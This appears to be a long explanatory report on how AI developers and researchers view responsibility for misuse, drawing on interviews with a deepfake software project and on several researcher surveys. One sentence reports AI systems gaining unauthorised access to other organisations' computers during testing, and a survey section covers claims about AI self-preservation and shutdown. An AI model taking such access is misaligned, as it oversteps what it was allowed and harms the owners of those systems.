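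### Four justifications for giving the tool to everyone

The project uses the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, copy and change the software. People who publish altered versions must do so on the same terms. Free-software campaigners call the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0", and members of the project treated it as something they had to accept. One leader said, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that." Widder and colleagues point out that a leader who complained about this lack of control had helped to choose the licence.

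The leaders could no longer change the licence easily, because they would need the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. They also had reasons to keep it. A moderator said that restricting use would "kill the project", which would get less free help and fewer ideas. Members also valued open code because outsiders can inspect it. One recalled that somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source face-swapping app. Inspection is a good defence against hidden code like this, but it doesn't help someone whose face appears in a pornographic video, because the software that made the video was working properly.

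Leaders discussed adding a filter against pornography and a watermark that identified videos as fake, both of which the licence would have allowed. Many members saw no point, since users could remove any safeguard from the code, and some thought forcing one on users would "actively invade" their computers. A leader also worried that people would copy the code and start a rival version without the project's ethics policy or its moderators.

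Members who believed deepfakes were inevitable often also made the argument about the licence. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. Another recalled that when GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, copies spread widely. When asked how likely it was that people had used the project to try to influence an election, a leader replied that without it they would have found another app. He added that face swapping was going to happen whether or not he took part.

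The inevitability argument is stronger here than it was for the French physicists in 1939, because several rival programs were already free to download. Someone who wanted to misuse this one would have lost little time by switching. The leader also worried that a rival version might be worse, and at least one competing project did link to a pornographic website. The same argument implies that the project did little extra good for artists and students, but the leaders didn't draw that conclusion. One said he was driven to make an "impenetrable area of computer science" as accessible as possible. They were also working to make the fakes more realistic, and existing rivals are a weaker excuse for an improvement that nobody else has made yet.

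One contributor expressed the neutral toolmaker self-image most clearly when he said that blaming the project was like blaming "the people that make the paint and the canvas". He asked whether anyone would blame Photoshop if a user put one person's face on another's body. Another member accepted that face swapping could do more harm than Photoshop, but still left its use to each person's conscience.

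Some members compared the project to paint, but a paint manufacturer rarely hears what its customers paint, whereas the project's leaders ran forums for their users, answered technical questions and received reports when the program crashed. The leaders also tried to influence how people used the program. They refused to help people who wanted to make pornography and banned some of them. One leader said refusing support was the best they could do, though he admitted that people with such plans wouldn't mention them.

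Some members also hoped that more deepfakes would teach people to be sceptical. A leader wanted to promote their use in satire as "inoculation", so that viewers would stop believing everything they saw. Another member suggested that if only a few rich experts had Photoshop, people would be much easier to fool with a doctored photograph.

This is a reasonable argument about fake news, and similar to the one the *FSGAN* team gave for publishing its method. It hardly applies to the women in most deepfakes, because a pornographic video can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. People who learn to distrust videos may also reject genuine ones. One member feared that as computers improved, nobody would be able to trust video evidence again. The interviews can't show how much scepticism people learn from fakes, or whether they become better at telling true from false.

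### What the members knew about misuse

One member disagreed with those who considered safeguards pointless. He thought a built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", because most people who wanted to make abusive pornography weren't interested in how the software worked and "just want the end result". He added that very good programmers could take it out.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse the program and only 20 of them can remove a filter. The filter stops the other 80 unless one of the 20 posts an unfiltered version that is just as easy to find and install. The disagreement is therefore partly about what happens after someone removes the filter. The leaders could have tested this by adding one, but they rejected the idea based on a prediction, which may have been correct.

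Some members relied on the software being difficult to use. One believed the leaders kept it difficult on purpose, to deter people with bad intentions who knew little about technology. This is hard to reconcile with the leader who wanted it to be as accessible as possible. Another leader thought people could recognise deepfakes by their poor quality, although he and his colleagues were trying to improve it. These members may sincerely have seen little danger, but their reasons for thinking so would no longer hold if the project met its goals.

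Other members knew about the harm and carried on. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using his software to make pornography. He said he tried not to read those parts because they weren't important to his work. He admitted that "you could argue that I should ban people as soon as I see" them, but he wanted the reports to improve the program. He also repeated that he couldn't stop people from using it.

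The crash reports are some of the best evidence in the study, because the leader had little to gain by mentioning them. They show that he knew about the misuse, and ignoring it is a textbook form of moral disengagement. Still, his defence had some basis. If he had banned these users from the forums, they would have lost technical support but kept the software, and he would have lost information about bugs. His choice shows that, in this case at least, he cared more about improving the software than enforcing the project's rules.

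Two of the project's leaders gave different accounts of how its rules originated. According to the interviews, Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had required people to log in to see it, and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the project wrote its public ethics statements in response to being delisted and blocked. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which was a condition for lifting the login requirement. Another leader remembered the ethics statement as something they all happened to agree on. Both accounts could be accurate, since the leaders may have long held these views and published them only under pressure.

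A rival project that promoted pornographic deepfakes reportedly faced no such restrictions. This fits the idea that pressure from platforms produced the ethics policy, but it is only one comparison, and the projects' leaders may have had different values from the start. The pressure changed what the project said in public and allowed in its forums, but the software remained available to anyone for any purpose.

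Reputation mattered to individual members too. One leader said he wouldn't feel "particularly bad" if someone used the project for something he disagreed with, because he wasn't naive. But he would mind if a video went viral with the project's name attached. Members also had moral limits that are harder to explain as concern for reputation. Many objected to using a person's face without consent, and one judged right and wrong by asking himself whether he would show a video to his mother.

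One interviewee, who ran a marketing firm that made deepfakes, said the firm followed the standards of journalists' associations. Maria Pawelec has studied such professionals in more depth. In interviews announced in the University of Tübingen's *Decent deepfakes?* (2024), she examined how aware professional developers were of the technology's effects and what part ethics played in their everyday work. As one project member noted, a company whose app swaps faces on its own servers can check every photograph for nudity first. The volunteers could not do this because they released their program as code that people run themselves. They were right that they had little control over their users, but this resulted from how they released the program, not from face swapping in general.

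### People who accept responsibility but don't look for harm

Academic computer scientists seem to view their responsibilities very differently. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 researchers at ten North American universities. Nine of the researchers worked mainly on AI or related subjects. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and another four said they spent none.

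Eighteen of the 20 researchers interviewed remembered at least one project with unintended consequences. One had put a prototype language system online, expecting few people to try it. Members of the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter. Thirteen researchers said such experiences had affected their later decisions, and three of them had dropped a project or an idea.

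Many interviewees thought their work was harmless because they meant well or because it was at an early stage. A researcher who worked on language models said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale probably wouldn't choose his or her team's model. Others lacked a method for predicting harm, or didn't want to slow down when their careers depended on publishing. They usually thought about harm when an ethics board, a funder or a conference made them write about it.

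Several participants said that other researchers believed scientists weren't responsible for the wider effects of their work. One mentioned "some machine learning people" who concentrated on algorithms and didn't worry about social issues. Perhaps researchers who believe this were less likely to agree to be interviewed, or perhaps some participants found it easier to attribute an unpopular opinion to a colleague. One participant came close to holding the view personally. This researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the NSA to spy on people, and had accepted this because it was more or less what the funding was for.

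People who build security and privacy software are even further from seeing themselves as neutral. *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt et al., 2024) reports interviews with 14 of them, who worked on products such as encrypted email, private browsers and an anonymity network. Most wanted to protect people from surveillance. One said they simply wanted "to do what is right in my eyes".

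Most of their teams nevertheless had no formal process for predicting harm and often relied on users to complain. One team had added a warning to an app that detects stalkerware, the hidden programs some abusers use to follow a partner's movements and messages. In some cases the warning may have also alerted the abuser, and the team heard about the problem from users after the release. Other interviewees knew that criminals used their products. The one who worked on the anonymity network said people sold drugs through it, and another said a social network had attracted ISIS.

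In these two studies, researchers who accepted responsibility and developers who chose their work for moral reasons also failed to look for harm, so it is harder to blame that failure on the neutral toolmaker self-image. The self-image could still make the problem worse, but neither study compares people who hold it with people who don't. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, 2024) describes barriers that could affect both groups, including the industry's fixation on innovation, the narrow scope of technical work, and incentives that favour profit and prestige.

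Despite those barriers, a privacy engineer in the study by Sri Ramulu's team was consulting centres that help victims of domestic abuse, because a badly designed feature could put the victims in more danger. The engineer had a personal interest in ethics, which suggests that an individual's view of the job can make some difference even without a formal process.

### Who else is supposed to deal with the harm

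Practitioners who say that someone else is responsible often mean someone other than the user. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, a third each from universities, government and companies. These practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves and divided the rest among many others. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, found a similar habit among 17 people who worked mostly at startups and small companies. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience at large technology companies.

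| Who is supposed to deal with the harm | Example from the interviews | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | A practitioner asks first whether a project is legal, and finds ethics too "nebulous" | Orr and Davis |
| The client | A practitioner gives advice and refuses illegal work, but leaves the final decision to the client | Orr and Davis |
| The product team | A machine-learning researcher says product teams decide what to do with the models | Deng and colleagues |
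| The government | A computational biologist expects it to notice anyone using the research to make bioweapons | Deng and colleagues |
| The ethics board | A doctoral student trusts it to remove most foreseeable harms | Do and colleagues |
| The person using the model at work | Startup staff expect this person to overrule a biased model | Hopkins and Booth |
| The machine | A practitioner imagines explaining a death as an accident in a very complicated system | Orr and Davis |

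Some of these expectations are mistaken. American university ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, the boards are not supposed to consider what the findings might do to society, so researchers can't rely on them to predict misuse.

The startups' expectation is more reasonable, but it depends on how people behave. Hopkins and Booth cite research showing that people tend to follow a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone. One healthcare company in their study considered its model's blind spots low risk because a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60, though the patient might not consider that low risk. Another company, which worked on pet diagnostics, was designing its software to emphasise how uncertain each prediction was. Both companies left the final decision to a human, but the second was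 doing more to help that person decide well.

Clients and product teams often have the power to decide, but they may lack the knowledge. One of the Australian practitioners said that accountability never came up with clients because they didn't understand how the algorithms worked. In the study by Deng's team, a researcher described a product team that built a model into new features before the paper explaining its limitations came out. Confidentiality agreements could also prevent researchers from finding out whether a product team was using their work. Widder and Nafus interviewed another 27 AI engineers about this problem in *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*. It arises because developers build AI systems from many existing pieces of software that pass through many hands. Under these conditions, "it's the product team's job" can accurately describe who has control,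 but the harm can still go unnoticed.

One Australian practitioner compared a technology provider to someone who builds guns for the army: "you just did your job and you made the tool." This answer combines two excuses, one blaming the person who uses the tool and the other blaming the employer. Someone who mainly blames the employer might stop building guns if the employer changed its policy, while someone convinced that toolmakers are neutral would see no need for the policy to change.

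### Toolmakers and nervous employees

The study by Deng's team contains a more direct example of the neutral toolmaker self-image. A researcher who worked on making computer graphics more efficient saw no need to consider the effects on society, "because the research outcomes are tools for other researchers". The self-image appears to have affected whether the researcher looked for harm. But faster graphics algorithms may be less dangerous than most AI research, so the researcher could have reached the same conclusion after careful thought.

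The computational biologist who relied on the government saw no need to worry about malicious use, and a virtual reality researcher at a financial technology company thought that regulators, security engineers and lawyers would deal with any problems. Deng's team then took both through a draft form that asked who might use their research and what could go wrong. Both identified ways people might accidentally misuse it, and agreed that these were worth thinking about. They had apparently underestimated the danger before filling in the form because they hadn't looked for it. They may also have been trying to be helpful to interviewers who had just given them a form about harm. Even so, this is some of the best interview evidence that people who leave others to deal with harm can end up noticing less of it.

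A junior computer vision researcher in the same study did consider how people, particularly users under 18, might misuse the face-swapping algorithm they were working on. The researcher didn't tell anyone on the team because the manager was excited about the work and the researcher didn't want to be "a buzz killer". Another interviewee said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising concerns with their managers.

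To an outsider, this junior researcher would look like a neutral toolmaker who thought misuse was somebody else's problem, because the paper or product would contain no warning in either case. Ethics training might help a person who had never considered misuse, but the junior researcher already knew about it and needed a safe way to say so. A third interviewee described an image algorithm that treated everyone as either male or female. The team didn't feel comfortable releasing it until they could do something about this, but a product manager pressed them to be quick.

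The volunteers on the deepfake project had no manager and earned no salary from it, but they kept distributing a face-swapping tool. This suggests that commercial pressure isn't necessary for such a decision. They did have other incentives, such as free help from contributors and admiration from other users.

In the summer of 2023, Deng's team interviewed people who worked on subjects ranging from hardware security to accessibility. Every company involved had at least 5,000 employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the time. A researcher who helps to train a small laboratory's most powerful model has a much better idea of where the work will end up. That researcher may find it harder to say that product teams keep that secret, and may also have more to lose by objecting. Staff at today's leading AI laboratories therefore may not reason the same way as the people Deng's team interviewed.

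### Why the reasons people give may not explain a release

Interviews are good at showing how people reason, including which options they considered, what they knew about misuse and whether their arguments are consistent. Analyzing the deepfake project's code would not show that its members disagreed about filters, or that a leader tried not to read parts of the crash reports. Interviews can also correct an outsider's guess about motives, as the junior face-swapping researcher's answer does.

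It is much harder to learn from these interviews why a release happened, because everyone Widder and colleagues interviewed belonged to a project that had already released its software. Even if ten of the eleven members had called deepfakes inevitable, teams that withheld similar software might have said the same thing just as often. Without interviewing those teams, nobody could tell whether the belief influenced the release.

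An anonymous Reddit user made the first release and the project's original leader made the second, so the later leaders' reasons can at most explain why they kept going. By then they had spent years on the software, made friends through it and earned some respect for it, which gave them a motive to be convinced by arguments for continuing.

The members also believed in Freedom 0, expected others to release similar tools, wanted free help and enjoyed the work. Those reasons might have been enough to keep a member on the project even if he had stopped believing that tools are neutral. So a member could sincerely hold that belief without it affecting the release.

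People may also adjust their answers to suit the interviewer. Widder and colleagues warn that self-reports are of limited use in explaining what people do, and Sri Ramulu's team says its participants may have exaggerated how much they thought about ethics. Even honest answers can be hard to compare. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), a study of 17 AI developers, found that those who judged actions mainly by their consequences typically understood accountability as a way to ensure quality. When one of these developers accepts accountability for a model, they may mean that they will test it thoroughly, and they could still leave all responsibility for misuse to the user.

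Researchers could learn more about what causes release decisions by interviewing teams before they make them, including some teams that end up releasing nothing. They could ask each team what would change its mind, then see whether the answer proves correct. They could also check interviewees' memories against records. For example, the deepfake project's GitHub history might show whether its ethics statement appeared before or after the login requirement. If someone invented a filter that users couldn't easily remove, the project members who had called filters pointless would have to either add it or give a different reason for leaving it out.

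## Surveys of AI researchers on responsibility, risk and openness

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers whether the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' real-world impacts. Two thirds agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the field sees itself as neutral toolmakers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the result surprised them, because developers have often found it easy to pass responsibility to users.

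The survey is probably the largest of its kind. The team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed answers from 4,260 of them, about 4% of those invited. Researchers who care about responsibility may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely as everyone else, two thirds of respondents would agree even if only half of the field did.

### Which makers the respondents had in mind

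A respondent can think creators are responsible without accepting any responsibility personally. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or other research organisations, and many of them may have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean OpenAI or Google. Members of the public distinguish between a company and its staff. After reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most accountable, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system. Only 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. AI researchers who think the same way could support accountability for makers while expecting their employer to bear all of it.

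Researchers could also think that makers are responsible for harm but that someone else should prevent it. The full report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), found that AI researchers and members of the public had different views on whose job it is to make sure AI is used safely. When the Alan Turing Institute (2023) asked people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% wanted laws and regulations to guide its use. The UCL report also found that researchers want the public involved once there is a technology to use, not when researchers are deciding what to build.

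This preference fits what O'Donovan's team calls a "division of moral labour", in which researchers are responsible for the research itself and everyone else for what people do with the results. The team's main evidence comes from an open question about respondents' single biggest worry about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One respondent called AI a powerful tool that people could misuse "in the wrong hands". Another had no worries because "it's just a software".

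O'Donovan and colleagues see a familiar pattern in these answers, in which people treat a technology and its creators as neutral and only its uses as a problem. They contrast these answers with a smaller number of worries about the technology itself or the people behind it.

| Worries about use | Share of answers | Worries about the technology or its makers | Share of answers |
|---|---:|---|---:|
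| Malicious use | 10.6% | Hype | 5.1% |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Poor performance | 4.0% |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Models nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| | | Development for profit | 3.2% |
| | | Sources of training data | 1.1% |
| Total | 26.8% | Total | 21.1% |

The totals count some people more than once, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. They are also closer than the contrast suggests, since bias in AI systems (4.5%) and the behaviour of large technology companies (2.1%) could reasonably go in the right-hand column too, which would raise its total to 27.7%. Researchers clearly worry about both, and which worry looks more common depends on how the team groups the answers.

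A person's worry about misuse is also weak evidence of whom they would blame for it. A researcher who felt fully responsible for a face-swapping model would probably still name misuse as their biggest worry, since most of the model's harm would come from it. The lack of detail in the responses may matter more. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that few of the respondents who mentioned misuse described a particular use. A team that worries about misuse without picturing a specific case, such as harassment or fraud, has little basis for deciding what to release.

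Other answers suggest that many researchers don't think of AI as neutral. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, while 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, which would matter less to someone who believed that only the uses of a technology can be good or bad. O'Donovan's team concludes that there is some evidence for a division of moral labour and some against a belief in neutrality. Both can be true of the same researcher, who might feel responsible for where the training data came from but not for what users do with the finished model.

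### Optimism without ignorance of the risks

If most researchers saw themselves as toolmakers, and this made them see less danger, they should be less worried than other people. They are more optimistic. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that in the UCL survey, 54% of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater.

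Researchers and the public most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about the benefits. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI would improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. Researchers' optimism therefore seems to come mainly from expecting more good rather than from overlooking the harm.

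A 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard had similar results. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used latent profile analysis to group them by their overall pattern of answers. According to O'Donovan's team, the largest group of scientists (40.9%) was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive about AI, compared with 4.4% of the public.

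Many AI scientists think that AI is risky and work on it anyway. This fits the hypothesis that researchers see the danger but hold others responsible for it, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that the benefits are worth the risks. However, both surveys asked about AI in general, and people can recognize the risks of a field while making an exception for their own project. Many of the academics Do and colleagues interviewed did this.

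### Inevitability and the wish for speed

In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, but the question didn't define it or specify a date. Tech Brew reports that four in ten respondents were against developers building AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to favour building AI quickly.

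This link is logically odd. The certainty that a powerful technology will arrive is no reason to hurry, and someone who thought it dangerous would want more time to prepare. Optimism may explain both answers, because respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. But 5% of them named existential risk or the control of advanced AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable, and they were less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). For some people, believing that AGI is inevitable probably makes the danger seem more real.

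The belief that AGI is inevitable is also about where the whole field will end up, so it doesn't show that someone else would soon release a particular piece of work. A researcher could be sure that AGI will arrive eventually and still think that nobody else would publish a given voice-cloning method for two years.

### What researchers think they should share

In autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 researchers, and 524 answered. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review of work that might do harm, though only 20% agreed strongly.

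The survey also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of a project. Each person rated three parts chosen at random. Eighty-four percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, training data and trained models.

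The other 78% were not necessarily worried about misuse. Researchers may also keep a model private because it belongs to their employer, contains other people's data or gives them an advantage over rivals. If nearly everyone shares their methods, withholding the model may achieve little, as with ALADDIN.

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about sharing, which suggests that commercial interests had little effect on their opinions about openness. Those interests could still shape what companies release, since managers can overrule their researchers. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review. This suggests that views about review depend on how much danger researchers see, regardless of what they think their job is.

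When the use of a technology is obvious, many researchers judge the work by that use. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Opposition was weakest for logistics software, which most resembles an ordinary business tool. But logistics software also kills nobody directly, so respondents may have been comparing how harmful the tools were rather than how general.

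Zhang and colleagues asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on such work. Of all the researchers surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. The dispute at Google over Project Maven, a military contract, suggests that fewer would do so. In 2018 some 3,000 employees signed a petition against the project, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned. The comparison is loose, because Maven used AI to analyse drone footage and did not fire weapons. Google also decided not to renew the contract, so most of the signatories never had to choose between staying and resigning. Few of the survey's respondents would have faced that choice either, because they were more likely to be academics than the people who didn't reply.

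### Whether it is wrong to release something easily misused

The most direct question about release comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. To gauge how responsible researchers feel for what others do with their systems, the survey asked whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed that it is.

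Some of the 41% who disagreed may have done so because they thought a system's benefits could outweigh its misuse, or that defenders needed access to it, not because they saw themselves as neutral toolmakers. The survey team admits that the question was vague, since the answer depends on how easily people could misuse the system and how researchers release it. The sample was also small and skewed. Its 327 respondents, who each had at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, were about 5% of those who qualified. More than half were in the United States, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter.

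Women were much more likely to agree than men (74% against 53%). Only a quarter of the respondents were women; with equal numbers of men and women, overall agreement would have been about 64%. Women may be quicker to imagine abuse because they are more often the targets of tools such as sexual deepfakes. They were also more likely than respondents as a whole to think AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war (46% against 36%). So the gap could reflect how much danger people see, how responsible they feel for it, or both.

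Michael's team also asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer. On several subjects the predictions were far off. Respondents expected 47% of the field to believe that better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems of machine learning, but only 25% did. On releasing easily misused systems, their average guess of 57% was almost exactly right. This makes it less likely that risky releases happen because researchers who object think they are in a small minority and stay quiet.

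Some respondents saw AI's status as a tool with no will of its own as a reason to scrutinize its developers more closely. They objected to a question that mentioned decisions by AI systems, because such decisions can be traced back to the people who choose the training data, design the model and deploy it.

Only 41% thought governments should regulate NLP systems, while 59% thought it unethical to release one that is easily misused. So at least some researchers think such a release is wrong but would leave the decision to the people who built the system.

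Some researchers both support openness and accept that makers are responsible. In the UCL survey, more than half of respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, a term the team did not define. If two thirds also thought creators were responsible for real-world impacts, at least one in six must have held both views.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind disagreements about catastrophic AI risk ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements, drawn from earlier interviews with AI researchers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for five of the statements.

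| Statement | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
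| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others, and they also wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. The last two statements belong to an opposing view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Field describes the two worldviews as distinct, but many respondents held parts of both. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% thought both.

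The "controllable tool" view is a belief about what AI is, not about who is responsible for it. People who hold it may still worry about misuse, because a criminal could control such a tool too. One respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. The survey gives some evidence that people who see AI as a tool worry less about losing control of it, but it doesn't show that they worry less about what users will do with it.

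Survey results also depend heavily on how questions are worded. In the UCL survey, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 77% of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both results can be accurate, since people can take a danger seriously without considering it their greatest worry.

Field also asked how well people knew ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that sceptics' views may stem more from unfamiliarity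 with the research than from disagreement with it.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. About 23% of the sample, or roughly 25 people, knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% represents about four of them. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the survey. They know these terms from their jobs and were by far the most worried group, so they alone could account for much of the link. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. The link was modest, too. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

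Field did run one experiment, which could have shown whether learning about the arguments changes people's minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random:

- an explanation of the risks by Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher
- a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
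- a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison

Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings moved slightly towards more concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

If unfamiliarity caused the scepticism, the texts about risk should have reduced it, so this result is evidence against Field's explanation. The evidence is weak because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text. If the groups' answers varied as much as they did before the reading, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to pass the usual test of significance. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but it would still detect only a fairly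 large effect from five minutes of reading. The texts were about dangerous AI, and none reminded participants of their role as toolmakers or asked what they would release.

### Why people may release what they say is wrong

Surveys cover general principles, but a team has to decide about a specific system. A researcher can sincerely believe that releasing an easily misused system is unethical and also believe that their own system is hard to misuse. This may partly explain why the academics in the study by Do and colleagues supported looking for unintended consequences but didn't do it themselves.

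Researchers can also accept responsibility for harm without promising to avoid every risk of it, just as drivers accept responsibility for accidents they cause and still drive. A researcher who agrees that creators should answer for the effects of AI may be thinking of fixing problems, paying compensation or explaining what went wrong, all of which happen after the release.

Researchers may also not know how to act on their opinions. In another part of their survey, Michael and colleagues found that 82% of respondents thought NLP researchers should make more use of other fields, such as linguistics and human-computer interaction, yet such work remained uncommon. They suggest that few people know how to get useful results from it. Predicting misuse calls for some of the same skills as working across fields. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that researchers want AI to reflect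 human values but pay little attention to social science.

Incentives can keep a whole field doing something that most of its members dislike. Of the NLP researchers surveyed, 88% thought the field focused too much on improving scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. An author who ignored benchmarks would still have had trouble publishing. Someone who delays a release over possible misuse faces a similar problem if competitors don't delay theirs.

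A future survey could directly compare researchers' opinions with what they release. The UCL team and Zhang's team both found their respondents through published papers, so a similar survey could ask respondents for permission to check which code and models they had posted. If researchers who called risky releases unethical published the weights of similarly dangerous models as often as their colleagues did, their stated sense of responsibility would have little effect on release.

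Even if everyone acted on their opinions, majority opposition might not prevent a release. Suppose ten teams independently build the same easily misused system, and each has a 59% chance of refusing to release it, in line with the 2022 survey. All ten would refuse only about once in 200 cases. If each had a 95% chance of refusing, at least one would still release the system about 40% of the time. Real teams talk to each other and copy each other's decisions, so these figures only illustrate how the inevitability argument could be persuasive even in a field where most people think the release is wrong.

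## What research papers say, and leave out, about how work will be used

Papers published before 2020 are better evidence than surveys of whether researchers think about responsibility without being asked. A survey prompts them to think about it, but the leading machine-learning conferences did not yet ask authors to discuss how their work would affect society. A team that warned about misuse in a 2018 paper did so because it thought the warning was worth including.

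### How researchers measure what papers contain

In a content analysis, researchers choose a set of documents, define what they are looking for, and mark, or "code", each passage that fits. They can choose documents at random to generalise to a whole field, or pick influential ones to learn what the field admires. Two people usually code some of the documents separately to check whether different readers reach the same answers.

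Simple agreement is misleading when coders are looking for something rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 papers and each finds two that mention a possible harm, but they pick different papers. They agree about 96 of the 100 papers, yet not about a single one that mentions harm. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement they would expect by chance:

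κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02², or 0.9608, so kappa is about −0.02, no better than guessing. If the coders had one of their two papers in common, they would agree on 98 papers and kappa would be 0.49. On the scale used in *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

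Machine learning papers are hard to classify consistently, even on factual questions. For *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), readers checked whether papers reported having several people label the same data. The readers agreed with each other 69% of the time in the first round and 82% in the second.

### What authors left out of the most cited papers

The best-known study of this kind is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021). The researchers studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. They also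 rated how well each paper connected its project to a social need and noted whether it discussed possible harm.

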